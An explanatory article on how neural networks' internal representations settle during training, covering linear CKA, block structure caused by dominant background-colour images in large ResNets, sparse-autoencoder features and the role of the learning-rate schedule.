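# How a neural network's internal representations form and settle during training

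## What does it mean for a network's internal structure to settle?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside those operations, until the outputs become useful. As the weights change, the network develops internal representations, which are the patterns of activity that an input produces inside it. Researchers track these representations during training to learn when they take their final form and how closely a half-trained network resembles the finished one.

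A network's internal structure can settle at different times depending on what is measured. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) followed an image network through 300 passes over its training data. The pattern of similarity between its layers barely changed after pass 20, but the representations that made up the pattern became stable much later.

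### Layers, steps and checkpoints

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. A layer with 64 neurons therefore produces a list of 64 activations for every input.

At each step of training, the program feeds the network a small batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how far the outputs are from the desired ones) and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 128 examples, and one of their datasets was CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. At that batch size, one epoch on CIFAR-10 takes about 390 steps, and 300 epochs take about 117,000. People who train language models usually count steps or tokens (the word pieces the model processes), because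 such a model may be trained on most of its data only once.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. It is a complete network, so anyone can load it later and run it on new inputs. Much of the work on language models relies on Pythia, a suite of models with public checkpoints. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, used Pythia's checkpoints at step 0, at each doubling from step 1 to step 512, and then at wider intervals up to the last step, 143,000.

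Every run also has a seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. A different seed gives a network with quite different weights but usually about the same accuracy.

### Why neurons do not line up

Two networks can't be compared by matching neurons with the same number, because the numbering is arbitrary. Neuron 17 of layer 5 in one network may respond to something different from neuron 17 of layer 5 in the other. If two neurons in a hidden layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds the same contributions in a different order and gets the same sum. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) starts from this symmetry, which holds for every hidden layer at once. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10<sup>89</sup> equivalent orderings, and nothing makes training runs with different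 seeds arrive at the same one.

Even the size of a single neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. Many networks use an activation function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, does not change such a network's output.

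*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 attempt by Wang and colleagues to match neurons between networks. They looked for groups of neurons in one network that could reproduce a group in another by linear combination, and vice versa. In the intermediate layers, they found only very small groups. Matching two layers of the same network is harder still, because the layers may not have the same number of neurons.

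### Linear CKA, step by step

Kornblith and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing how layers arrange inputs. For example, two layers arrange pictures of ships and horses alike if both produce similar activations for two ships and very different ones for a ship and a horse, regardless of which neurons are active. Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) scores how similar the two arrangements are.

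To compute it, one first chooses a set of evaluation inputs, which may come from outside the training data. Nguyen and colleagues used test images, while Diehl Martinez and colleagues used the last training batch. Feeding *n* of these inputs to the network and recording one layer's activations gives that layer's representation, a matrix *X* with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. A second layer gives a matrix *Y* with rows for the same inputs and possibly a different number of columns.

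The next step is to center each column by subtracting its mean, so that a neuron with the same activation for every input contributes nothing.

The next step is to build a table of similarities between inputs, *XX*<sup>⊤</sup>. The entry for two inputs is the dot product of their rows in *X*. It is large and positive when both inputs move the layer's activations away from the average in the same direction, and negative when they move them in opposite directions. The table's rows and columns both correspond to inputs rather than neurons, so the tables of any two layers have the same size.

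Finally one multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the size of each table so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Here ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The right-hand form gives the same value and takes less computation when a layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs.

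A case with four images is small enough to do by hand. Layer A has two neurons and layer B has one. The table gives the raw activations, with the centered values in parentheses.

| Image | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright ship | 5 (2) | 3 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Dark ship | 5 (2) | 1 (−1) | 2 (1) |
| Bright horse | 1 (−2) | 3 (1) | 0 (−1) |
| Dark horse | 1 (−2) | 1 (−1) | 0 (−1) |

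In layer A's table of similarities, the bright ship has a similarity of 2·2 + 1·1 = 5 with itself, 3 with the dark ship, −3 with the bright horse and −5 with the dark horse. The same row in layer B's table is 1, 1, −1, −1. Multiplying the matching entries gives 5, 3, 3 and 5, which add up to 16. The other three rows also give 16 each, so the overlap is 64. The squared entries of A's table add up to 272, whose square root is about 16.5, and the same calculation for B's table gives 4. The score is 64 / (16.5 × 4), or about 0.97.

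Swapping layer A's two neurons or doubling all of its activations doesn't change the score. More generally, rotating a layer's activations or scaling them all by the same factor leaves the score the same. Stretching a single direction does change it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between any two layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs (and activations of full rank). Such a score would be unusable for many of the layers people care about.

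As a sanity check, they also trained ten image networks of identical design from different seeds, then compared each layer of one network with the layers of another to find the most similar one. Linear CKA identified the layer in the corresponding position 99.3% of the time. SVCCA, an older similarity score, did so 9.9% or 15.1% of the time, depending on the variant.

Four images can only illustrate the arithmetic. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that the plain formula approaches 1 even for random activations when neurons far outnumber inputs. A corrected estimator removes this bias. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) applied such an estimator to batches of 256 test images, so they never had to hold a whole dataset's activations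 in memory.

### What the score weighs most

A layer's first principal component is the single direction along which its activations vary most across inputs. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on down. Each component gives every input one value, namely the input's position along that direction. Let *u* be this list of *n* values, scaled to length 1, and let *λ* be the amount of variance that the component explains. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA is then

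$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

The comparison pairs every component of one layer with every component of the other and takes the squared dot product of each pair. This is 1 when the two components place the inputs identically or in mirror image, and 0 when they are orthogonal. Each pair's weight is the product of the variances that its two components explain.

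The four images show how lopsided this weighting is. Layer A's components happen to be its two neurons. One separates ships from horses, with *λ* = 16, and the other separates bright from dark, with *λ* = 4. Layer B matches the ship–horse component perfectly and scores 0.97. If layer B were instead a neuron that separates bright from dark, it would match a component of layer A just as perfectly but score only 0.24. Brightness accounts for a fifth of layer A's variance, yet the original layer B loses only 0.03 for carrying no information about it.

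As the first component's share of the variance approaches 100% in both layers, the other terms approach zero and the score approaches ⟨*u*<sub>X</sub>¹, *u*<sub>Y</sub>¹⟩², the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists of values. In large image networks, many layers are close to this extreme.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

The layer-similarity heatmap compares the layers of a network at a single checkpoint. The colour of each cell shows the linear CKA score for one pair of layers, with layers ordered from input to output along both axes. The diagonal is always 1 because it compares each layer with itself, and a long run of similar layers appears as a bright square.

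Similarity to the final model compares a layer at an intermediate checkpoint with a layer of the fully trained network, usually the same layer, on the same evaluation inputs. If *X*<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> is the representation of layer *i* at time *t*, and *T* is the end of training, this similarity is CKA(*X*<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>, *X*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>). The heatmap instead consists of the scores CKA(*X*<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>, *X*<sub>j</sub><sup>t</sup>), which compare layers within a single checkpoint. When people confuse the two, it is usually because similarity to the final model can also be drawn as a grid of layers.

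A heatmap of similarity between layers can stay the same even when what the layers respond to changes completely. One example is a toy network with one neuron per layer, evaluated on four images. At an early checkpoint, every layer responds only to the first image, with activations proportional to 4, 0, 0, 0. By the end, every layer responds only to the last image, with activations proportional to 0, 0, 0, 4. At either checkpoint, any two layers have a similarity score of exactly 1, so the two heatmaps are identical. But comparing an early layer with a final one, using the centered values 3, −1, −1, −1 and −1, −1, −1, 3, gives a score of (−4)² / (12 × 12), or about 0.11. With 10,000 images instead of four, that score would be practically zero.

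*Logic Before Language* (2026) also compared heatmaps with each other, correlating the corresponding off-diagonal entries for language models trained from three seeds, and found correlations above 0.99. These correlations show only that the heatmaps have similar patterns, and the representations themselves may still differ. In the image networks of Nguyen and colleagues, two seeds could both produce a bright square in their heatmaps even though the layers inside one square had very low similarity to the layers inside the other.

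### What counts as settled

Researchers have used the word, or near equivalents such as "converged" and "stable", for at least three conditions.

The most common criterion for settling is a threshold on similarity to the final model. Diehl Martinez and colleagues classed a layer as converging early if its similarity score reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training. This threshold is lenient, since for a representation with one dominant component, 0.45 corresponds to an angle of about 48 degrees between the early list of values and the final one. It works well enough for separating faster layers from slower ones, which is how they used it, but a layer at 0.45 is still far from its final state.

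Any such curve must end at 1, because at the last checkpoint the formula compares a matrix with itself. This is true whether the representation had settled or the computing budget ran out. For example, suppose a representation has a single component whose list of values turns by one degree per epoch throughout training. If training stops after 90 epochs, similarity to the final model is 0 at the start, 0.75 at epoch 60 and 0.97 at epoch 80. The curve rises and flattens out as if the representation were settling, although it is still changing at the same speed. If the same run stops at epoch 45, similarity reaches 0.75 at epoch 15 instead. A rise close to the end is therefore weak evidence of settling, and a score that gets near 1 early and stays there for most of the run is much better evidence.

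Others look for small changes between successive checkpoints. *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) reports that neighbouring checkpoints of an image encoder scored above 0.95 from step 30,000 onward, and describes the representation as stabilising. This avoids the built-in ending, but small changes can add up, as in the turning example, where neighbouring epochs score 0.9997 throughout. Closeness between neighbours also depends partly on step size. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that with bounded gradients, and activations that depend smoothly on the weights, a small enough learning rate keeps the change in activations at each step below any chosen limit. Many training runs, including those of Nguyen and colleagues, steadily lower the learning rate towards the end, which may be part of why their representations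 change little in the last epochs.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measures settling more carefully. The model, OpenCoder-1.5B, trained on two trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that respond to it most. Doing this twice at the same checkpoint, with two sets of prompts drawn from one design, gave sets of neurons that differed by 16%, which is the measurement noise. Wilam then compared checkpoints a fixed distance apart. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the turnover beyond that noise fell from 40% of the set early in training to 30% near the end, still about twice the noise. None of the 169 sets had stopped changing by the last checkpoint. On a side branch of the run where the learning rate fell, turnover slowed for all 169, but the mix of training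 data changed at the same time, and Wilam does not attribute the slowing to either.

The remaining condition is that the network's function has stopped changing, as measured by its outputs, loss or accuracy. Python's grammar dictates the token that follows 16 of the elements in Wilam's record. The loss at those positions reached its floor within the first 4% of training, but the neurons involved kept changing for the other 96%. This does not by itself mean that the geometry was changing, because a rotation of a layer's activations changes which neurons are most involved but leaves linear CKA at 1.

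A network's internal geometry can also settle before its function does. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes small models, trained on tasks about the positions of cities, whose representations were essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training, while the loss kept falling slowly and accuracy kept rising. So we can't safely infer that either the geometry or the function has settled just because the other has.

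"Unchanged function" could mean the same accuracy or the same answer on every input. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, starting both members of each pair from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and then both trained on the same mixed data in the same order. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They still gave different answers on about 3% of test images, and their average CKA over the two layers compared was about 0.86. The study compares two networks rather than two moments in one network's training, but a single network's predictions and representations can also change while its accuracy stays flat.

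### Individual features

Linear CKA scores whole layers, and a high score does not show that two layers contain the same individual features, as Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. To study individual features, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied to small language models early on. An SAE is a small model trained to reconstruct the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*), nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a direction *d*<sub>i</sub> from a learned dictionary and sums the results, giving *x̂* = Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) *d*<sub>i</sub> + *b*, where *b* is a constant offset. Training brings *x̂*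 close to *x*, while a penalty or a fixed quota keeps the number of non-zero entries small. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used dictionaries 64 times as large as the layer's width and allowed 32 active entries at a time. A feature is one direction in the dictionary together with the inputs on which it is active, and researchers can track two of its properties separately during training. The firing pattern is the set of values *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) across many inputs, which shows what the feature responds to. The decoder direction *d*<sub>i</sub> is what the feature adds to the activations when it fires. A feature can keep firing on the same words while its decoder direction turns, so whether it has settled may depend on which property one measures. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible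 Subspaces*, found that some features reappear when one trains another SAE from a different seed and others do not, although the ones that reappear carry most of the useful signal. When a feature is missing at a later checkpoint, the network may therefore have lost it, or the new SAE may have divided up the same activations differently.

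## Why do long runs of layers in large image networks look alike?

In many large image networks, a long stretch of consecutive layers, sometimes hundreds, has nearly the same representation according to linear CKA. Nguyen and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and called it block structure. In 2022 they traced it to a small share of the evaluation images, often ones with a plain background of one particular colour. These images produce such large activations that they almost entirely determine the similarity scores.

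### Large networks, small training sets

Both studies used ResNets (residual networks), a common design for image classifiers. A ResNet consists of units of a few layers each. A shortcut adds each unit's input to the output of its layers, so if *x* enters a unit and its layers compute *F*(*x*), the next unit receives *x* + *F*(*x*). A ResNet's depth is its number of convolutional layers, which scan the image for learned patterns, and its width is the number of patterns each layer scans for. ResNet-164 has a depth of 164 at the standard width, and ResNet-38 (10×) has a depth of 38 at ten times that width.

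In the 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained narrow ResNets with depths from 32 to 164, and shallower ones at up to ten times the standard width. They recorded activations after every operation, not just after convolutions, so a ResNet-164 can have a layer 500. The heatmap of a small network looks like a checkerboard. In a 2021 blog post, they attribute this pattern to the shortcuts, because representations taken just after a shortcut resemble each other more than they resemble those inside a unit. In deeper or wider networks, a large bright square appears, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. The square appeared in every seed they plotted for a large network, although its size and position varied.

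Whether a network develops a block depends on its size relative to its training set. When the researchers kept the design fixed and trained on fewer images, with the classes still balanced, narrower and shallower networks developed blocks too. They computed all of these heatmaps on the same full test set, so the difference came from training. On CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten, narrow networks had no block at depth 164 but had one at depths 218 and 224.

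The layers inside a block still apply a nonlinear transformation, since they set about as many activations to zero as the layers outside it. Shortcuts make it easy for a layer to pass a representation along unchanged, but they don't fully explain blocks, because wide networks without shortcuts also develop them (deep ones train too poorly without shortcuts to be a useful test).

These runs of similar layers, called blocks, contribute little to the classification. Researchers trained a linear probe on each layer, a simple classifier that predicts the image's class from that layer's activations alone. The probes became more accurate from layer to layer in networks without a block, but barely improved inside one. Deleting units one by one from the middle stage of a network with a block also had little effect on its test accuracy, while similar deletions did more harm in networks without one.

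### The same component in every layer, but not in every seed

Inside a block, each layer's first principal component explains a large fraction of the variance, so it largely determines the CKA scores. This component is nearly the same from one layer to the next. When Nguyen and colleagues subtracted it from every layer and recomputed the heatmap, the block almost vanished. In networks without a block, the first component explained much less of the variance, and subtracting it hardly changed the heatmap.

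Comparing networks trained from different random seeds made these blocks of similar layers harder to explain. For a small network such as ResNet-38 at standard width, a heatmap comparing the layers of two seeds looks much like the heatmap of either seed alone. In large networks, the layers outside the block still show some similarity between seeds, but the blocks do not match.

The finding seemed to support conflicting explanations. If the shared component captured a real property of the images, we would expect different seeds to produce roughly the same one. But it would be odd for so many layers to preserve an accident of training so faithfully, and for nearly every large network to have such a component.

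### A few images with very large activations

To resolve this, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) looked at which images the first component responds to. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Patch Camelyon, a medical dataset of 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue, where the task is to detect tumours. Veeling, Linmans and colleagues introduced Patch Camelyon in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018). A ResNet of depth 80 was enough to produce a block on Patch Camelyon. Nguyen and colleagues trained each design from ten random seeds and measured the representations on the full test set.

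The researchers projected every test image onto the first component of a layer inside the block, which gave one number per image. The distribution of these numbers had two peaks. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. The researchers called these images dominant datapoints.

The dominant images of a network look alike. In one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, they all had backgrounds in shades of blue. In another, with the same design but a different seed, they had white backgrounds. Within each network, the same images were dominant at layers 250 and 500, which explains why the first component changes so little across the block. On Patch Camelyon, the dominant images in one network shared a clear pink background, and large dark spots were another common trait. Networks without a block had no such images. Their projections formed a single peak,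 and the images with the highest values differed between layers.

So the component does capture a real property of the images. The dataset has several simple properties that the component could capture, and the seed affects which one dominates.

A made-up example shows how a few images can outweigh thousands. Suppose a layer has 64 neurons and the test set has 10,000 images. The activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, except that 100 of the images are also shifted by 100 along one direction. The variance in that direction is then about 100, against 1 in each of the other 63, so it accounts for 61% of the total. Linear CKA increases its influence further by weighting each pair of components, one from each layer, by the product of their variances. The dominant pair gets a weight of 100 × 100, while a pair of ordinary components gets 1 × 1. Two layers whose activations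 match only in the shift of those 100 images would score about 0.97. Without those images, they would score close to zero.

Real dominant images behave similarly. Inside the block, their activation vectors are far longer than the median for other images in the same batch, and they point in similar directions. Images with longer activation vectors tend to have larger projections on the first component.

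### Removing the images, or everything except their colour

If the dominant images produce the block, the block should disappear when we leave them out of the measurement. Nguyen and colleagues took three ResNet-164 networks trained from different seeds, ranked the test images by their projection on the first component of layer 300, and recomputed the heatmaps without the top 10%. The block disappeared in all three, and the first component's share of the variance fell substantially. In one network, leaving out the top 1% was enough. Removing the dominant images also eliminates the blocks that appear when CKA uses other kernels.

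The number of dominant images varies between networks, which may be why 1% was enough in only one case. In one random batch of 128 test images, 14 were dominant for a ResNet-38 (10×) but only two for a ResNet-164.

This test changes the evaluation images but not the network's weights, so a block in a heatmap depends on the images as well as the network. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still showed a block when evaluated on distorted CIFAR-10 images or on CIFAR-100, which has different classes but was collected the same way. Tissue images from Patch Camelyon gave a very different heatmap. We can't tell from this test what removing images with blue or white backgrounds from the training data would do.

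The researchers then tested whether the background colour alone was responsible, since an image with a blue background may also contain a plane or a bird. They made solid-colour images by copying the top left pixel of each image across the whole frame. In the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, the solid blue images produced even larger activations than the originals, but solid white ones did not. The network trained from the other seed showed the reverse. Solid green produced no strong response in either network. On Patch Camelyon, a solid pink image also produced larger activations inside the block than the tissue image its colour came from. This is strong evidence that these layers respond to the colour itself, because the solid images contain nothing else.

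*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023), a study of how groups of unusual images affect training, offers a possible explanation for why training would amplify something as crude as a background colour. A bright blue sky fills much of an image and already produces large activations in a network with random weights. It also helps predict the label, because CIFAR-10 images with such a sky most often show planes. Early in training, the network has no features that could distinguish a plane from a bird, so relying on the sky is a quick way to lower the loss. The steps that lower the loss fastest may therefore strengthen the network's response to the sky.

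To check this, Rosenfeld and Risteski fed a synthetic block of sky colour to a ResNet-18 throughout its training on CIFAR-10. The size of the network's response grew rapidly at first, then slowly declined as the network learned to use other information. They did not study block structure, and their network was much shallower than a ResNet-164, so the connection to block structure is only a plausible guess. It also explains the early growth better than the end result, because the dominant images in a network with block structure still have very large activations when training ends.

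Other long runs of similar layers may have a different origin. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) found one in a plain network with 12 hidden layers and no shortcuts. It also found that linear probes stop improving well before the last layer in ResNets and the older VGG networks. In VGG-19, the probes came within 5% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7 on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has more training images but also ten classes, and a layer or two later on CIFAR-100. This point seemed to depend on the number of classes rather than the number of images. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, using fewer training images from the same classes was enough to make a block appear.

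The two results could concern different phenomena. In the later layers of VGG-19, Masarczyk and colleagues saw images of the same class move closer together and the classes move further apart. Layers that all group images by class would score as similar even without dominant images. But grouping by class should also make the layers similar across networks trained from different seeds, since the classes are the same, and the blocks in large ResNets differ from seed to seed.

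### Training large networks without a block

The removal test shows that a block depends on certain evaluation images. Changes to the training procedure show that blocks aren't an inevitable result of network size.

Since background colour accounted for several of the blocks, Nguyen and colleagues tried colour augmentation, which randomly alters the colours of the training images. They dropped entire colour channels and varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. This reduced the block structure in large networks, as one would expect if a reliable background colour had caused it. But the reduction may also have come from the more varied training set, since having more training data makes a block less likely.

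A more direct approach was to penalize the dominant component itself. At each training step, the researchers estimated *λ*, the variance that a layer's first component explains, and divided it by the total variance of the layer's centered activations *X*. They then added the following term to the loss:

$$\alpha\,\max\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\|X\|_F^2}-0.2,\;0\right)$$

The penalty is zero when the first component explains no more than 20% of the variance, a limit the researchers chose after looking at networks without a block. Above that limit, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess, and *α* sets its strength. Because finding the first component exactly at every step would be slow, the researchers kept a running estimate of its direction and multiplied it by *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*X* once per step, which pulls it towards the direction of greatest variance. They applied the penalty only from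 the second stage onward, where blocks usually appear.

The penalty eliminated the block, and accuracy did not suffer. The table shows test accuracies for some of the networks.

| Training data | Network | Standard training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6% of the images | ResNet-56 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 6% of the images | ResNet-38 (10×) | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10, all images | ResNet-164 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
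| CIFAR-10, all images | ResNet-38 (10×) | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-224 | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-38 (10×) | 80.5% | 81.1% |

Across all the reported networks, the gain was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on the full CIFAR-10, 0.6 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 to 1.4 on the small subset. At the very least, a large network does not need a dominant component to classify well.

Some ordinary training methods had similar effects even though nobody designed them for this purpose. One is Shake-Shake regularization, which Gastaldi (2017), in *Shake-Shake regularization*, proposed as a remedy for overfitting. Each unit of the network gets two parallel branches, *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub>, and during training the unit's output is

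$$x+\alpha F_1(x)+(1-\alpha)F_2(x)$$

Here *α* is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the strength of the penalty above. At test time it is fixed at 0.5. Shake-Shake eliminated the block at every network size Nguyen and colleagues examined. Transfer learning, which starts training from the weights of a network already trained on other data, weakened the block but left it visible in the largest network. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 did the same, with the clearest effect in deep networks.

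Shake-Shake, transfer learning and the penalty also made representations more alike across networks trained from different seeds. This fits the dominant-image explanation, because the score can reflect what the networks have in common once no single component outweighs the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues warn against concluding that removing the block made these networks more accurate, because any change to training that targets the block may affect accuracy in other ways. Shake-Shake, for example, is designed to reduce overfitting, and the penalty may reduce it too. The researchers also tuned the penalty's strength, trying values of 0.1, 1 and 10, and tuning an extra setting can by itself improve accuracy slightly.

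In the 2020 paper, narrow networks reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at depth 110 and 73.9% at depth 164, with no block at either depth. ResNet-224 had a block and also reached 74.0% with standard training. Extra depth had therefore stopped improving accuracy before any block appeared, so the block can't be the main reason it stopped.

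## When does the pattern form, and when do the examples behind it settle?

The experiments on blocks described so far used fully trained networks. Nguyen and colleagues also saved checkpoints during training and repeated their measurements on each one. Blocks appeared early, but the set of images responsible for them kept changing for much longer. In one network, the representations were still far from their final form at epoch 240 of 300.

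### What the researchers tracked

The main run trained a ResNet-110 of standard width on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. The learning rate, which scales every adjustment to the weights, followed a cosine schedule, falling smoothly from its peak towards zero along half a cosine wave.

For each checkpoint, the researchers plotted the layer-similarity heatmap and a second grid showing how similar each of the checkpoint's layers was to each layer of the finished network. If a block already had its final contents, the same bright square would appear in both plots. The researchers also identified the dominant images at each checkpoint.

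Batch normalization complicates measurements of a half-trained ResNet. A batch normalization layer subtracts the mean from each channel's activations and divides by their standard deviation. During training, it computes both numbers from the current batch. A finished network normally uses averages accumulated during training instead, but early in training those averages may fit the test images poorly. The researchers therefore left batch normalization in training mode whenever they compared checkpoints. This makes an image's activations depend slightly on the other images in its batch, but the procedure was the same at every checkpoint, so it is unlikely to account for large differences between them.

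### An early pattern with changing contents

The researchers measured the first component's share of the variance in every layer over the first 100 training steps. It began to explain most of the variance at around step 30, when the network had processed about 3,840 images (30 batches of 128), less than 8% of one epoch.

A block also requires neighbouring layers to share their dominant component. Some structure was visible in the heatmap by the first epoch, and its appearance hardly changed after epoch 20 of the 300-epoch run.

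For much of the first half of training, the representations inside the block differed considerably from those in the finished network, even though the block already had its final shape. The dominant images also changed substantially after the block was clearly visible.

These two observations are related, because the dominant images largely determine the CKA scores inside a block. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images dominate a layer equally at each of two checkpoints, and 50 of them are the same both times. If the first component explains nearly all the variance, the CKA score between the checkpoints is only about 0.24. So a low score doesn't mean that every dominant image has been replaced.

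The differences between seeds also formed near the start of training. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that both the initial weights and the batches of images contribute to these differences. The seed fixes both, so comparing seeds can't separate their effects.

### Three more training runs

A second ResNet-110, trained from a different seed, took slightly longer to reach the final shape of its block. Its early checkpoints had very low similarity to the final model. The dominant images kept changing long after the heatmap had stopped.

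The wide network, ResNet-38 (10×), had a block by epoch 10, but its representations did not stabilize and resemble the final ones until around epoch 90. The researchers measured how an image that was dominant at the end of training activated the network at earlier checkpoints. Before epoch 90, the image had a small projection on the first component and did not strongly activate the layers inside the block. If dominant images produced the early block too, they must have been different images.

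ResNet-164 settled in more than one transition. The researchers again followed an image that was dominant at the end of training, and it gained and lost its large activations more than once. Its projection was small at initialization and larger at later checkpoints, but it dropped at epochs 120 and 240. The network's representations at those two epochs were also highly dissimilar to the final ones.

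The length of the image's activation vector dropped along with its projection onto the first component. That length doesn't depend on the component's direction, so the image was producing smaller activations, and the drop in projection was not just the component turning away from it. Choosing an image because it is dominant at the end doesn't explain the drops either, since that guarantees a high value at the end but doesn't force the value to rise and then collapse at epoch 240. The researchers only had the network's state at the checkpoints they examined, so these measurements can't show how long each drop lasted.

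It is less certain how early the block formed in ResNet-164. According to the caption of its heatmaps, a block was present by epoch 10, but the same sentence names ResNet-38 (10×), apparently because the researchers reused that network's caption.

### Does the falling learning rate explain the settling?

A simple explanation for late stability is that the learning rate becomes too small for much to change. The cosine schedule allows a rough check. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, give the standard formula. Without an initial warm-up period, the learning rate *η* at epoch *t* of a run lasting *T* epochs is

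$$\frac{\eta(t)}{\eta_{\max}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

For *T* = 300, this gives the values below. The third column is the sum of the learning rates over all remaining steps, divided by the sum for the whole run. It roughly measures how much further the weights could move if the gradients stayed the same size.

| Epoch | Learning rate, share of peak | Summed rate still to come | Observation |
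|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 87% | ResNet-110's heatmap has nearly its final appearance |
| 90 | 79% | 44% | ResNet-38 (10×) begins to resemble its final state |
| 120 | 65% | 30% | ResNet-164 is far from its final state |
| 240 | 10% | 1.3% | ResNet-164 is again far from its final state |

ResNet-38 (10×) settled while the learning rate was still at 79% of its peak, so settling does not require a very low rate. ResNet-164 was still far from its final state when the rate had fallen to about 10% of its peak, so a rate that low does not guarantee settling. The rest of its change happened during the last 1.3% of the learning rate summed over training, but the last 60 epochs still contained more than 23,000 steps, each of which could move the weights a little.

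A lower learning rate does make the weights move less. Belloni and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, first at a constant rate and then at a falling one. The weight updates were much larger during the constant phase, but the loss improved only modestly then and dropped sharply once the rate began to fall. Small changes to the weights can therefore have a large effect on what a network does. They did not measure representations, so their experiment makes a late change in ResNet-164 more plausible but doesn't explain it.

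The nominal learning rate may also understate how much a network with batch normalization can change. Multiplying all the weights before a normalization layer by the same positive number does not affect the layer's output, because the normalization cancels the change in scale. What matters is the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, pulls against the gradient steps, which make such weights larger. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, derives the point at which the two effects balance:

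$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|x\|}=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}$$

Here *g* is the gradient, *x* is the layer's weights and *λ* is the strength of the weight decay. A gradient step has length *η*‖*g*‖, so its length relative to the weights is √(2*λη*). The relative step therefore shrinks with the square root of the learning rate. At epoch 240, a learning rate at 10% of its peak would still give a relative step at about 31% of its peak. If we add up relative steps instead of learning rates, the last 60 epochs account for 4.9% of the total rather than 1.3%.

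Nguyen and colleagues also used weight decay, but they did not measure these ratios. Defazio found that the formula closely matched the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, under a cosine schedule. The match broke down near the end, when the learning rate fell faster than the weights could adjust. If ResNet-164's weights were already lagging behind the rate by epoch 240, its relative steps would have been smaller than 31% of their peak, and closer to 10% if the weights had hardly shrunk. Even 31% is a large reduction, so the check is still evidence against the idea that a low rate alone fixes the representation in place.

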